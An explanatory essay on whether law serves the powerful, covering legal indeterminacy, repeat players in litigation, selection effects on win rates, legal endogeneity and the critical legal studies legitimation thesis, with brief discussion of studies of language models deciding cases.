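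The argument does defeat the claim that existing incomes are fair because the law simply let people make their own agreements. The worker's consent to $50 can't show that the property rules are fair, because those rules are the reason he settled for $50. But the argument is about the law's content, so it doesn't show that owners wrote the rules. Nor does it show that a judge who evicts a trespasser is choosing policy, since the rule against trespassing may be clear.

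### Disputes that never reach court

The realists' argument is much stronger as a claim about some cases than about all of them. *Global indeterminacy* means that law never, or almost never, settles a dispute, while *local indeterminacy* means that it leaves some disputes open, mostly those that reach the higher courts.

Llewellyn agreed with parts of both views. He thought legal technique always allowed more than one correct answer. In a single day's opinions from one state court, he counted 26 ways the court had handled its own precedents, all of them correct in his view. But he thought that in about six appeals out of ten, judges saw the sensible result so clearly that lining up the authorities was almost automatic. He thought these cases were easy because the judges could sense what the situation required, and that the rules alone would not have been enough. It seems to follow that judges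 with different experience might find different cases easy.

The main reply to global indeterminacy is that courts see an unusual selection of disputes. Suppose 1,000 tenants fall behind with the rent, and the law clearly favours the landlord in 980 cases. Most of those tenants will pay or leave, because a lawyer would tell them they would lose. Of the 20 uncertain disputes, perhaps ten go to court and two are appealed. Someone who reads only the two appeals may conclude that the law settles nothing, although it settled most of the 980 clear disputes without a hearing. The Supreme Court's cases are even less typical, because it chooses most of them and often takes those on which lower courts have disagreed.

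This is a convincing answer to anyone who thinks judges can decide everything as they like, but a weaker defense against the charge that law encodes power. The 980 tenants gave up because the law of property is clear, and Hale's argument was about exactly such rules. The few uncertain cases also have a disproportionate effect, because the court's decision becomes the rule for later tenants. Frequent litigants have some choice over which of these cases reach a court. The critical legal scholars of the 1970s used indeterminacy in a more radical argument about inequality.

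### Thirty-one judges and a language model

Judges respond to some influences unrelated to law or policy. *Generative Gap Filling* (2026) cites a study in which Shai Danziger and two colleagues found that judges granted parole less and less often during a session, then more often again after a meal. Keren Weinshall-Margel and John Shapard objected that prisoners without lawyers tended to come at the end of a session, which could explain much of the pattern. Even if hunger does affect judges, it makes the law arbitrary but doesn't make it serve the powerful.

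Real cases can't easily show what influenced a judge, because they differ in so many ways. In 2016 Holger Spamann and Lars Klöhn published an experiment in which 31 American federal judges decided the same appeal in an international war crimes case. They varied whether the lower court's decision agreed with a precedent and whether the defendant seemed sympathetic, which was legally irrelevant. The precedent had no detectable effect on the judges' decisions, but sympathy for the defendant had a large one. In their written reasons the judges discussed precedent and policy and did not mention the defendant's character. This fits Holmes's view that the real grounds of a decision are often unconscious, although the judges may have been aware of those grounds and chosen not to write them down.

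With thirty-one judges and four versions of the case, only about eight judges decided each version. The precedent was also fairly weak, so a judge could reasonably have given it little weight.

In *Judge AI*, Eric Posner and Shivam Saran (2025) gave the case to OpenAI's language model GPT-4o. The model's decisions depended strongly on the precedent and not on sympathy. Law students who took part in the experiment had done the same. Posner and Saran tried various prompts to make the model decide more like the judges, but none worked. They called it a formalist judge.

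The students and the model both followed the precedent, so it must have been clear enough to follow, and the judges' freedom in this case didn't come from a gap in the rules. The judges may have departed from the precedent because of bias, or because experience had taught them when a rule fits a case badly. Posner and Saran give the second possibility enough weight to argue that AI should support human judges rather than replace them. The model's consistency also has a drawback, because a judge that always follows precedent will reproduce any unfairness in it.

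Irrelevant factors also influence newer models. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (2026) tested five, including two versions of ChatGPT 5. Prestige swayed them less than it sways people, but they were more likely than people to judge someone morally better just for being a victim.

### Votes for the richer side

Lee Epstein and Mitu Gulati counted how often businesses won in the Supreme Court. Under Earl Warren, chief justice from 1953 to 1969, businesses won 29 per cent of the time, according to Liptak's *Supreme Court Increasingly Favors the Rich, Economists Say* (2026). Under John Roberts, who became chief justice in 2005, they won 63 per cent of the time.

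Win rates are hard to interpret because the cases change along with the judges. If companies know the Court is friendly to them, they will appeal weaker cases and lose some of them, so the win rate may understate how much the Court has changed. It may overstate the change if the Roberts Court took more cases that business had wrongly lost in the lower courts.

Prat, Scott Morton and Spitz (2026), in *Ruling for the Rich*, tried to separate the justices' influence on decisions from the influence of the cases they heard. From a database of 9,341 cases, they kept the 5,012 since 1953 in which the justices disagreed. Research assistants then read the opinions and found 1,782 cases in which the decision directly moved resources towards the side likely to be richer or the side likely to be poorer. They coded the 2007 decision that let the government regulate greenhouse gases, for example, as "pro-poor",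 because companies and their shareholders would pay while the public would benefit.

In the 1950s, Republican and Democratic appointees voted for the richer side about equally often. Newspapers reported that by 2022 Republican appointees did so about 70 per cent of the time and Democratic appointees about 35 per cent, a gap of 35 percentage points. The research paper's main figure is a gap of 47 points.

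Both figures are right, but they measure different things. The 70 and 35 per cent are shares of the justices' actual votes. For the larger figure, Prat and colleagues used a statistical model to estimate how far each case and each justice leaned towards one side. They then estimated the equivalent shares for a typical appointee of each party in a neutral case, which were 74 per cent for Republican appointees and 27 per cent for Democratic ones. Lopsided cases narrow the raw gap because most justices vote the same way in them whatever their party, as these invented figures show.

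| Type of case | Cases | Republican appointee's votes for the richer side | Democratic appointee's votes for the richer side |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Neutral | 50 | 37 | 13 |
| Strongly favours the richer side | 25 | 24 | 19 |
| Strongly favours the poorer side | 25 | 6 | 1 |
| All cases | 100 | 67 | 33 |

The two justices are 48 points apart in neutral cases (74 per cent against 26) but only 34 points apart overall.

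The coding counts only direct effects, although a power company may pass the cost of climate rules on to its customers, including poor ones. It also goes by which side is likely to be richer, without measuring anyone's wealth. That makes it a poor basis for the claim, which Prat and his colleagues make in a newsletter from the progressive group Roosevelt Forward, that the Court increasingly favours the "ultra-rich". Because the study leaves out unanimous decisions, it provides little evidence of how often the law is clear enough for justices of both parties to agree.

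These problems don't account for the gap. Appointees of both parties read the same statutes and precedents in the same cases, so a difference this large must come mostly from something the justices brought with them. The gap is strong evidence for local indeterminacy. It doesn't show which group departs from the law, because the coding doesn't record who had the better legal argument. It also doesn't show that anyone set out to help the rich, because Republican appointees may share a method of interpretation that tends to favour companies. Prat and his colleagues suggest that their economic measure predicts votes better than labels such as "textualist", but the size of the gap alone can't establish this.

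If justices make policy, voters still have some influence over it by electing the presidents and senators who choose the justices. That influence depends heavily on when justices die or retire. Republican presidents held office for 32 of the 52 years from 1969 to 2020 and made 15 of the 19 appointments. Jimmy Carter made none in his four-year term, while Donald Trump made three in his first term.

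## Why do those who litigate often come out ahead?

Judges can decide only the cases that reach them, and the parties have a lot of control over which cases do. The legal scholar Marc Galanter argued in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974) that this control favours parties that go to court often, even if every judge is impartial. He called a party that litigates many similar cases a *repeat player*, and one that litigates rarely a *one-shotter*. An insurance company is a repeat player, and the injured driver who claims against it is usually a one-shotter.

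Repeat players are usually, but not always, richer than their opponents. A wealthy man on trial for fraud may be a one-shotter, while a homeless alcoholic whom the police keep arresting is a repeat player who gains almost nothing from the experience. The advantages go to parties that expect more cases, have little at stake in any one of them and have the resources to pursue their long-term interests.

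### What repeat players can do

Some advantages begin before any dispute. The repeat player writes the standard contract, demands the deposit and keeps the records that later serve as evidence. A manufacturer that expects complaints about a part can pay for research to defend it, as *Do the "Haves" Still Come Out Ahead?* (1999) points out. Repeat players also have lawyers with experience and get to know court officials. Galanter cites a study of a court where the clerk scheduled cases to suit large creditors and seemed more willing to believe a creditor he knew than a debtor he didn't.

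Having little at stake in any one case helps a party bargain. Suppose an injured driver has an even chance of winning $100,000 or nothing. She may accept $35,000 because she can't afford to lose. An insurer with a thousand such claims would pay about $50,000 per claim if it fought them all, so it saves $15,000 on average each time someone settles for $35,000. One-shotters do have one advantage, since they can fight as hard as they like without worrying about future dealings with the other side.

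Repeat players can also *play for rules* by seeking decisions that will help them in later cases. A mother fighting for custody of her only child doesn't care how the case affects other parents, but a tax authority may care more about the rule than about the money. Galanter quotes Stewart Macaulay's study of a law that let car dealers sue manufacturers for acting in bad faith. To get an interpretation that would guide its staff, a manufacturer could afford to spend $40,000 on a case it could have settled for $10,000. It could settle with dealers who had strong facts and fight those who had weak ones. Most dealers wanted money more than precedents, so they took the settlements.

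Repeat players also learn from experience which rules will matter in practice, so they can give way on those that nobody is likely to enforce and save their money for the others. One-shotters who win a favourable rule often lack the knowledge or money to get it enforced.

### Lopsided law from impartial judges

Suppose an insurer faces 100 disputed claims for storm damage to roofs, and its policy excludes roofs that the owner failed to maintain. In 80 claims the owner had neglected the roof for years, and in the other 20 the owner had missed a single inspection. The insurer expects to win the 80 and lose the 20, so it pays the 20 owners in full and fights the rest. If its forecasts are right, the courts publish 80 decisions, all in the insurer's favor. Every decision is correct and every owner with a good claim gets paid, but the published cases leave out the fifth of disputes in which the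 owner was right.

The record is still lopsided if the insurer's forecasts are wrong one time in ten.

| Claims | Number | Insurer is right | Owner is right |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Settled | 20 | 2 | 18 |
| Litigated and published | 80 | 72 | 8 |
| All | 100 | 74 | 26 |

The insurer was right in 74 per cent of the disputes but won 90 per cent of the published cases. A lawyer or a language model that learned the subject only from those cases would think owners' claims are weaker than they are.

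Suppose an owner who missed two inspections sues the insurer. The judge finds dozens of opinions on why neglect defeats a claim, and very few on how much an owner can overlook and still be covered. An impartial judge who reasons from these cases may well rule for the insurer, and that ruling becomes another precedent. Lawyers will then advise owners to accept lower settlements, so the bias also affects people who never go to court.

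The mechanism has limits. Courts follow the reasoning in earlier cases rather than the number of cases on each side, so one clear ruling for an owner could outweigh many for the insurer. To prevent such a ruling, the insurer has to settle almost every strong claim, and an owner who cares about the rule can refuse the money. Galanter suggested that weaker parties could organise and become repeat players, as civil rights groups have done. He also noted that lawyers for accident victims tell one another what insurers paid, which gives even settlements some of the force of precedent.

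### Employees who win the money and lose the precedent

The Family and Medical Leave Act of 1993 lets many American workers take unpaid time off to recover from an illness or to care for a new baby or a sick relative. Catherine Albiston's *The Rule of Law and the Litigation Process* (1999) examines judges' opinions interpreting the act. An employee with a strong case can often get a settlement, which produces no opinion. If she wins at trial, the jury usually gives no reasons. But a judge who throws out a weak case before trial will often write an opinion explaining why the act doesn't protect the employee. The early opinions that guide later judges can therefore come largely from cases that employees lost, a problem Albiston called the paradox of losing by winning.

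In *Institutional Inequality and the Mobilization of the Family and Medical Leave Act*, Albiston argues that procedural rules themselves screen out the cases most likely to lead to generous readings of the act. That would leave some of the bias in place even if employers never thought about precedent.

But the bias doesn't seem to have stopped employees from winning. Fortune's *More Employees Are Suing Over Family Care and Winning* (2016) describes a study of lawsuits over family responsibilities, a wider category made up mostly of pregnancy discrimination claims. Employees won about 70 per cent of the time, more than twice as often as in other employment cases. One might expect a lower figure if the precedents had badly narrowed employees' rights, unless their lawyers had responded by taking only the strongest cases.

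### Counting wins

The largest early test of Galanter's theory was Wheeler, Cartwright and colleagues' *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead?* (1987), which sampled 5,904 decisions by the supreme courts of 16 American states between 1870 and 1970. Appeal courts usually uphold the decision below, so a party that mostly defends appeals will have a good record whatever its strength. The study allows for this by using *net advantage*, the share of its own appeals that a party wins minus the share that its opponents win against it. City and state governments won 48.2 per cent of their appeals and their opponents won 36.4 per cent of theirs, which gave the governments a net advantage of 11.8 percentage points.

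When a stronger party faced a weaker one, the stronger party's net advantage was only 5.2 points. It was larger in some relationships, reaching 19 points for landlords against tenants, though that figure comes from fewer than 100 appeals. In private disputes, the advantage shrank from 6.3 points in the late nineteenth century to 1.8 after 1940.

Better lawyers explain part of the advantage. A weaker party won 43.9 per cent of its appeals when it had a law firm and its opponent had a lawyer working alone, and 30.9 per cent when the positions were reversed. But stronger parties kept an advantage of 5.4 points even when both sides had firms.

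Donald Songer and Reginald Sheehan found much bigger gaps in the federal courts of appeals, where businesses were nearly 20 points ahead of individuals and the federal government was more than 40 points ahead of businesses. Their 1992 study covered only one year and three of the twelve regional courts. Songer, Sheehan and Haire's *Do the "Haves" Come Out Ahead over Time?* (1999) used published decisions from all the regions between 1925 and 1988. It found that stronger parties did better throughout that period, even after allowing for the judges' ideology.

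The pattern weakens or reverses in some other courts. The table gives net advantages in percentage points, rounded from figures that Songer and colleagues collected.

| Party | US state supreme courts | US courts of appeals (1986) | US Supreme Court | Canadian Supreme Court | Philippine Supreme Court |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Government | +12 (city and state) | +45 (federal) | +36 (federal) | +20 (federal) | −11 (all levels) |
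| Big business | +6 | +6 | −19 | +15 | no figure |
| Other business | +3 | +2 | −12 | −6 | −9 |
| Individuals | −2 | −18 | −17 | −10 | +14 |

In England's Court of Appeal, governments did better than companies, which did better than individuals. Early studies of South Africa and India also found that stronger parties won more. In the Philippines, individuals did best, and the political scientist Stacia Haynie suggested that courts in developing countries may favour redistribution to appear more legitimate. At the US Supreme Court, poor people had a net advantage over state governments, and results depended more on the justices' ideology than on the parties' resources. Brace and Hall's *"Haves" Versus "Have Nots" in State Supreme Courts* examined all 6,750 cases that state supreme courts decided in 1996 and also found that the court's circumstances strongly affected the outcome. Repeat play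 therefore seems to give a moderate advantage that other influences can easily outweigh.

### When the company chooses the forum

Many American companies require their customers and employees to take disputes to a private arbitrator instead of a court. The company, as the repeat player, also writes the contract and chooses the procedure. Alexander Colvin, who studies employment relations, examined 3,945 employment cases that the American Arbitration Association closed between 2003 and 2007. Employees won 21.4 per cent of the 1,213 cases that ended in an award, a lower rate than at trial. They did worse against employers that had several cases, and also when the same arbitrator handled more than one of an employer's cases.

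An employer with many cases may win more often simply because it has a competent personnel department that settles employees' strong claims early. The result for repeated pairings of the same employer and arbitrator is more worrying, because arbitrators need the parties to choose them again and only the employer is likely to come back.

The best-known figures on consumer arbitration are more extreme but weaker evidence. In 2007 the campaign group Public Citizen reported that arbitrators working for one company, the National Arbitration Forum, had ruled for businesses in 94 per cent of its California cases. Most of these were claims for unpaid credit card debt, which lenders usually win in court as well. The Forum stopped handling consumer arbitration in 2009 after Minnesota's attorney general accused it of hiding its ties to debt collectors.

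### What a win rate can't show

George Priest and Benjamin Klein argued in "The Selection of Disputes for Litigation" (1984) that win rates are weak evidence of whether the law is fair, because disputes with a predictable result, such as those of most tenants who are behind on rent, rarely reach a court. Suppose every claim has a strength between 0 and 100, courts find for the plaintiff above 50, and lawyers can judge a claim's strength to within five points. Then only claims between about 45 and 55 go to court, and plaintiffs win about half of them.

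Now suppose hostile judges raise the standard to 80. Everyone with a claim between 50 and 80 loses a right to payment. But the claims that go to court now fall between about 75 and 85, and plaintiffs still win about half of them.

The selection of cases for litigation is a serious problem for anyone who reads bias or fairness directly from win rates. A book based on more than 6,000 state supreme court cases found that 47 per cent of the decisions favoured equality, according to an Election Law Blog post by the researchers interviewed in Law360's *Why State High Courts Unlikely To Act As Independent Force*. Priest and Klein would expect a figure near half under almost any law, so this one does not show that the law is balanced. Win rates still carry some information. The same study found that most states ranged from about 40 to 60 per cent, with a few further out, and state appeal courts in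 Wheeler's sample upheld about 60 per cent of decisions. If selection worked perfectly, these figures would all be closer to half.

Priest and Klein also recognised that the win rate moves away from 50% when one side has more at stake. An insurer that cares about the precedent will fight only its stronger cases and win most of them. A high win rate for repeat players therefore fits Galanter's account of how they choose cases, but it doesn't show that the rules already favour them.

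Government victories also complicate the picture, because a government beating a company in court isn't evidence that the rich control the law. When Wheeler and colleagues looked only at private disputes between businesses and individuals, the businesses' advantage was 3 points, which could easily have been chance. Governments may win because judges defer to elected officials, or because criminal defendants whose appeals cost them nothing bring many weak ones. Choosing cases carefully doesn't fully explain the federal government's success. Galanter cites evidence from the 1960s that it took only a tenth of its eligible defeats to the Supreme Court and won about 70 per cent of those appeals, but appellants in general won about two-thirds. The government stood out more when it was defending, winning 56 per cent of those cases when most parties in that position lost.

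*A Classic at 25* (1999) concluded more bluntly that nobody had yet shown that repeat play matters in litigation, or even that the "haves" come out ahead there. It also argued that success in court explains little of their power outside it. Hale's argument supports this, since property law gives landlords power over tenants who never go to court.

### Petitions that never arrive

Win rates also leave out people who don't get to court. The US Supreme Court waives its fees for people who can't afford them, many of whom are criminal defendants. Jonathan Kastellec and Anthony Taboni's *A Database of the United States Supreme Court's Shadow Docket, 1993–2025* (2026) shows that the number of petitions from people with a fee waiver fell from 6,850 in 2006 to about 2,400 in 2024, a much steeper drop than for paid petitions. Excluding cases that the Court sent straight back to a lower court, fewer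 than 6 per cent of the petitions it granted in the 2020 to 2024 terms came from people with a fee waiver.

Some of the fee-waived petitions that have disappeared were probably good ones, unless the Court has become stricter. Kastellec and Taboni describe most fee-waived petitions as frivolous, but if only hopeless ones had disappeared, the Court would now be granting a larger share of the rest. The share has stayed at around 1.6 per cent, which would mean about 110 grants in 2006 and 38 in 2024.

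Nobody is sure why the number fell. The legal news site Balls & Strikes mentions plea bargains in which defendants give up their right to appeal, and public defenders who may not want to bring cases to a conservative Supreme Court. The Court also bars some poor litigants from filing further petitions without paying a fee. In a January 2026 dissent, Justice Ketanji Brown Jackson counted hundreds of these orders, including one against a prisoner who had filed six petitions in 14 years. These orders are probably too few to explain a drop of more than 4,000 petitions a year. The Court now has fewer poor defendants' cases to choose from when it makes rules for them.

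### Does litigation make the law efficient?

The economists Paul Rubin and George Priest argued in 1977 that pressure from litigants could improve the law. Suppose sparks from trains burn $150 worth of crops on each farm every year, and a $100 guard would prevent the fires. If railways don't have to pay for the damage, and farmers can't easily make a deal with them, the crops burn. If railways do have to pay, they fit the guard. The rule that railways don't have to pay is more wasteful, so people have more to gain by challenging it.

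Suppose the wasteful rule attracts ten challenges a decade and the efficient rule two, and judges, without considering efficiency, overturn whichever rule is in force in one challenge out of ten. The wasteful rule will then last ten years on average and the efficient one fifty, so litigation will make the law efficient five-sixths of the time.

Rubin's version of the efficiency argument depends on both sides having a lasting interest in the rule, so it conflicts with Galanter less than it seems to. Rubin thought that if the railway expected to be in court for decades and each farmer expected to sue once, the law would move towards what the railway wanted, whether or not that was efficient. Galanter thought most litigation was roughly like this, such as a finance company suing a debtor or a landlord suing a tenant. The efficiency argument works better for disputes between a union and an employer,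 or between two large firms.

### When compliance becomes the law

Organisations can shape legal rules without choosing their cases carefully. The sociologist Lauren Edelman called this *legal endogeneity*, meaning that the law's content comes partly from the organisations it is supposed to regulate.

The Civil Rights Act of 1964 banned discrimination at work but didn't spell out how employers should comply. Personnel managers and lawyers filled the gap with written policies, training and internal complaint procedures. These spread from firm to firm because advisers recommended them as protection against lawsuits, and they came to be seen as standard practice for a responsible employer. Lawyers then cited them in court as evidence of fair treatment, and judges began to accept them. In 1998 the Supreme Court let employers use their own complaint procedures as part of a defense against some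 claims of harassment by a supervisor. The defense applied if the employer had taken reasonable care to prevent and correct harassment and the employee had unreasonably failed to use the procedures it offered.

Edelman and several colleagues, including Albiston, tested the theory on 1,024 federal employment discrimination opinions from 1965 to 1999. They found that judges increasingly treated such procedures as a sign that an employer hadn't discriminated, often without asking whether the procedures worked. Judges were most likely to do this when the employee had little clout.

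This deference can be justified. If a complaint procedure stops harassment, a court has good reason to reward the employer for having one, and employers may know better than judges what works in an office. The objection is strongest when the court doesn't check whether the procedure works, because a firm can then get the same legal protection from one that employees are afraid to use.

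## Does law make inequality look fair?

A complaint procedure can make a workplace look fairer to a judge than it is. Critical legal studies (CLS), a movement of mostly American law professors who first met in 1977, made a similar claim about law as a whole. They argued that courts and legal rules look fair enough to persuade people that the inequalities around them are fair too.

CLS scholars inherited the legal realists' view that rules often leave judges a choice. Most realists wanted judges and officials to make such choices openly, with better information about their effects. In *Reconstructing Critical Legal Studies*, Moyn (2024) thinks the realists stopped too early. In his view, they showed that no class hierarchy was natural or necessary, but then proposed only to adjust the existing one. CLS scholars asked why people put up with that hierarchy.

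### Arguing both ways

In *Form and Substance in Private Law Adjudication*, Kennedy (1976) examined the conflict behind judges' choices in private law, which governs dealings between individuals, such as contracts. He found that lawyers drew on two opposed moral views. *Individualism* holds that people may pursue their own interests as long as they respect others' rights, while *altruism* holds that they should make some sacrifices for the people they deal with.

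Lawyers also disagree about whether laws should be written as rules or standards. A rule that people can make binding contracts from the age of 21 is easy to apply, but it excludes some mature 20-year-olds and includes some immature adults. A standard that let people make contracts once they were mature enough to choose freely would avoid those mistakes, but an official could use it to favour friends. Kennedy argued that individualists tend to prefer rules and altruists tend to prefer standards.

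Suppose a café's lease lets the landlord evict the owner if her rent is more than five days late, and she pays on the sixth day because a bank transfer failed. An individualist judge will say that she agreed to the deadline and that businesses need predictable rules. An altruist judge will say that the landlord must act in good faith and that one day did him no harm. Lawyers accept both as legal arguments, and the same person is often drawn to both. Kennedy argued that no neutral calculation, such as adding up how far each result satisfies people's wants, could decide between them, because they rest on different ideas of what people owe each other. Many of the realists, by contrast, had trusted policy analysis to settle what the rules left open.

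Roberto Unger's "The Critical Legal Studies Movement" (1983) used such conflicts to argue for social change. In his account, contract law mainly lets people agree to whatever terms they like, but a weaker principle stops them from taking unfair advantage of each other. A lawyer could start from contracts where courts already apply the weaker principle and ask why it shouldn't govern ordinary employment contracts too. Unger didn't expect judges to go that far, but he wanted to show people that existing law already contained the beginnings of a different society.

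In *On "The Critical Legal Studies Movement"*, Finnis objected that Unger misunderstood how lawyers reason about contracts and used "indeterminate" in shifting senses. The objection has some force. Weighing two principles is harder for a judge than applying a fixed deadline, but that doesn't mean every result is equally correct.

Conflicting principles also don't explain why the café owner accepts the landlord's position in general. Robert Gordon's explanation in "Critical Legal Histories" (1984) is that a legal system gets its power less from punishing rule-breakers than from persuading people that no other world is worth wanting. People describe their own lives using legal categories such as "landlord", "shareholder" and "employee". An employee angry about her wages may consider asking for a rise or looking for another job, but it may never occur to her that the law could give workers a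 share of the firm. Gordon therefore wanted historians to show how often the law could have developed differently.

### A causal claim in three steps

The claim that law sustains hierarchy by making it appear natural, necessary or fair is called the *legitimation thesis*. In the version that concerns fairness, it has three steps:

1. Law treats people in ways that look fair, for example through open trials and rules that sometimes go against the powerful.
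2. People who see this infer that the wider social order, including who owns what, is fair.
3. They resist that order less than they otherwise would.

Any of these steps can fail. The café owner may think the judge treated her decently and still think the rents are unfair. Or she may think the courts are as unfair as the rents, and pay because she is afraid of the bailiffs. In both cases the landlord gets his money without legitimation, so obedience alone is not evidence for the thesis.

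### The gallows and the pardon

Hay (1975) gives the best-known historical example in *Property, Authority and the Criminal Law*. Between 1688 and 1820, the number of English laws that carried the death penalty rose from about 50 to more than 200, and almost all the new ones protected property. Parliament often passed them without debate. In 1764, for example, a minor clause in an act setting up a linen company made it a capital crime to break into a building to steal linen.

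Yet executions didn't rise to match. About half of those condemned to death in the eighteenth century escaped the gallows, mostly because the king pardoned them on condition that they went to the colonies. Reformers pointed out that juries and victims were reluctant to send people to their deaths, so milder and more certain punishments would help catch more thieves. Parliament refused to repeal a single capital law until 1808.

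Hay's explanation is that the system protected the gentry's authority better than it protected their goods. England had no regular police force, so the ruling class, which he estimated at no more than 3 per cent of the population, depended on other people's deference. He thought the criminal law produced this deference through what he called majesty, justice and mercy.

Judges displayed the law's majesty through ceremony, riding into the county town twice a year to the sound of trumpets and putting on a black cap to pronounce a death sentence. The justice lay in procedure so strict that a prosecution could fail because the written charge called the accused a "farmer" instead of a "yeoman". Even a nobleman, Lord Ferrers, was hanged in 1760 for murdering his steward, and for decades defenders of the law retold the story as proof that it treated everyone alike. According to *R V Earl Ferrers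 (1760)* (2019), the courts had shown him unusually little leniency.

Mercy depended on personal connections. A victim could decide whether to prosecute, and a condemned labourer needed a respectable person to ask for his pardon. A landowner who forgave a poacher might make him sign a letter of thanks for the county newspaper to print. In Hay's view, the gentry opposed reform because strict enforcement of a fixed code would have taken away this power to threaten and forgive.

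### What the poor believed

The legal historian John Langbein disagreed with almost all of this in *Albion's Fatal Flaws* (1983). He argued that most victims of theft were ordinary people, and that these victims and the jurors made most of the decisions, rather than the ruling class. He preferred an older explanation of the capital laws, that lawmakers relied on the threat of hanging because they had no police to catch thieves and few other serious punishments. Many of the new laws restored a death penalty that offenders had learned to avoid through a legal privilege called benefit of clergy.

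Langbein drew on Peter King's count of the reasons that appear in pardon cases from 1784 to 1787.

| Reason for a pardon | Mentions |
| --- | --- |
| Good character or earlier conduct | 126 |
| Youth, old age or infirmity | 61 |
| Circumstances of the crime | 56 |
| Poverty of the convict or family | 33 |
| Respectability of the convict or family | 13 |

Hay argued that respectable connections saved far more people than pity for the poor did. In King's count, respectability makes up less than 5 per cent of the reasons for pardons, and most of the people who vouched for a convict's character were of middling or modest rank. These figures badly weaken the claim that pardons were a tool of class favouritism. They do less to weaken the claim that pardons made people loyal, because a pardon given for good reasons is probably more persuasive than one given as a favour.

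Langbein's most famous objection was that Hay's thesis could not be tested, because opposite facts would both support it. By what Langbein called the "legitimation trick", hanging a lord helped England's ruling class by making the law look fair, yet letting lords kill whomever they pleased would also have shown class rule.

This is right about class rule in general, but the legitimation thesis is narrower. If lords had killed with impunity, historians could still say that the rich ruled England, but they could hardly say that the rich ruled by making the law look fair. The thesis also implies that people who saw the gentry obey the law should have been more willing to accept their rule than people who saw them ignore it. The bigger problem is that hardly any evidence survives of what the poor believed.

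Most of Hay's evidence came from the rulers, and he accepted that labourers may have acted grateful without being convinced. Crowds rioted at executions, and popular literature mocked the law. Hay replied that the loudest disrespect came from London, where few people had personal ties to a landowner. But that comparison suggests that deference depended on knowing a landowner who could help or hurt you, and it is little evidence of whether anyone admired the courts. People may also have accepted the criminal law because it protected them. Hay noted that thieves probably stole from far more poor people than rich people.

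### Evidence from the living

Alan Hyde, a law professor, extended this doubt to modern societies in a 1983 article. He argued that few ordinary people know much about legal doctrine, and that there is little evidence it shapes the beliefs of those who do. Habit, self-interest and fear of punishment may be enough to explain why people obey. For example, a worker who can't afford to lose a week's pay may decide against striking even if she has no view about contract law.

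Hyde's objection is strong against any version of the thesis in which subtle court opinions pacify the public. It is weaker against Hay's version, because the crowd at an execution could see that the condemned man was a lord without understanding the law of homicide. Some defenders of the thesis reply that law mainly persuades judges, officials and owners. This seems plausible, because those groups know the doctrines, and people who believe they are in the right may defend their position more firmly. But it changes the thesis, which was supposed to explain why the people at the bottom don't resist.

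The psychologist Tom Tyler found better evidence that procedures affect belief. For *Why People Obey the Law* (1990), he interviewed 1,575 people in Chicago and about half of them again a year later. Those who thought the police and courts had treated them fairly saw these authorities as more legitimate, even when they hadn't got the result they wanted. People who saw the authorities as legitimate also reported breaking fewer laws, such as those against speeding and shoplifting. Tyler's survey can't rule out that law-abiding people think better of the police. He also asked about the authorities and not about the distribution of wealth, so the survey doesn't show whether people who think the courts are fair conclude that society is fair too.

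Experiments on fair treatment have had mixed results. In Australia, researchers had police follow a respectful script at randomly chosen roadside alcohol checks, and drivers' opinions of the police improved. When researchers tried something similar in Scotland, drivers' opinions got worse.

James Gibson, Milton Lodge and Benjamin Woodson came closer to Hay's subject in 2014. They told a national sample of Americans about a Supreme Court decision that the respondents disliked, and showed some of them pictures of a judge's robe, a gavel and the Court's building. More disappointed respondents were readier to see the decision challenged, but only if they had not seen the pictures. The pictures also affected how far general support for the Court led people to accept the decision, and this effect was largest among those who knew little about the Court. This answers Hyde well, because it shows that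 law can win acceptance from people who know little about it. But the study covers only one ruling, and acceptance in a survey may not last if somebody loses their home because of the ruling.

Other experiments test whether people's moral views change when they learn that something is illegal. In a 1967 study, Leonard Berkowitz and Nigel Walker found that students' judgements of an act moved somewhat towards the law, but moved more when they heard what other students thought. People may therefore treat a law partly as evidence of what other people believe.

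Avery (2025), in *AI and the Erosion of Law's Moral Authority*, calls this moral pull the law's "halo". In a survey and two experiments, one on court rulings and one on statutes, people gave the law less moral authority the more AI had contributed to it. So people seem to care about who makes a law as well as what it requires, which supports the idea that law's persuasive power depends on how it looks. Avery regards this loss of authority as a threat to society, but anyone who accepts the legitimation thesis might see it as partly a gain, since people would be quicker to ask whether a law deserved their respect.

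Together, these studies make it likely that fair procedures and solemn courtrooms increase acceptance of courts and their decisions. There is very little evidence that this acceptance extends to an unequal society. Researchers could test whether it does by showing people fair or unfair trials and then asking them about wages and rents.

### The case against rights

Some CLS scholars thought that rights, which most people regard as protection for the weak, helped make inequality look fair. Mark Tushnet and Peter Gabel published versions of this critique in 1984.

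Tushnet argued that a right in the abstract settles very little. In 1968 the US Supreme Court held that the right to free speech protected a union picketing a shop in a privately owned shopping centre. By 1976 the Court had decided that it didn't, although the wording of the constitutional right hadn't changed. The picketers' right to speak conflicted with the owners' right to their property, and neither right determined which should give way.

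Gabel's objection was psychological. He argued that people who think of themselves as holders of rights come to see others as possible invaders and look to the state for recognition they could get from each other. A picketer who says "I have a right to stand here" is appealing to a judge, when she could ask the shoppers to join her instead.

Pursuing rights can also divert a movement into the courts. Lawyers take over from organisers, members wait years for a ruling, and the movement has to turn its aims into requests that a judge can grant. A union that wants a say in how a company is run may end up arguing about where its members can hand out leaflets. If it loses, it has spent its money, and even if it wins, the public may conclude that the workers now have what they wanted.

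The best replies came from Black legal scholars. Patricia Williams, in "Alchemical Notes" (1987), described how she and Gabel had each looked for a flat in New York. Gabel gave a $900 cash deposit to strangers, without a lease, a receipt or keys, because he felt the trust was mutual. Williams rented from friends and still signed a long, detailed lease. As a Black woman, she expected people to doubt her reliability, and a formal contract let her deal with them as an equal by keeping the distance between people that Gabel wanted to escape.

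Some critics of rights wanted people to talk about their needs instead. Williams answered that Black Americans had described their needs for generations, without political success. For people the law had once treated as property, having rights meant that others had to recognise them as persons.

In "Race, Reform, and Retrenchment" (1988), Kimberlé Crenshaw argued that CLS exaggerated how far law wins the consent of people at the bottom, because segregation held Black Americans down largely by force, and racism did more than legal ideas to secure white people's support for the system. Civil rights protesters demanded rights that the country already claimed to respect, which embarrassed the government into acting. A vague right can be useful for this purpose because protesters can march without waiting for a court to accept their reading of it.

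But Crenshaw kept part of the legitimation thesis. When the "whites only" signs came down, the law looked fair, and many white people concluded that any remaining inequality was Black people's own fault. She thought activists had to appeal to rights despite this risk, because they had few other ways to make demands that the rest of society would recognise.

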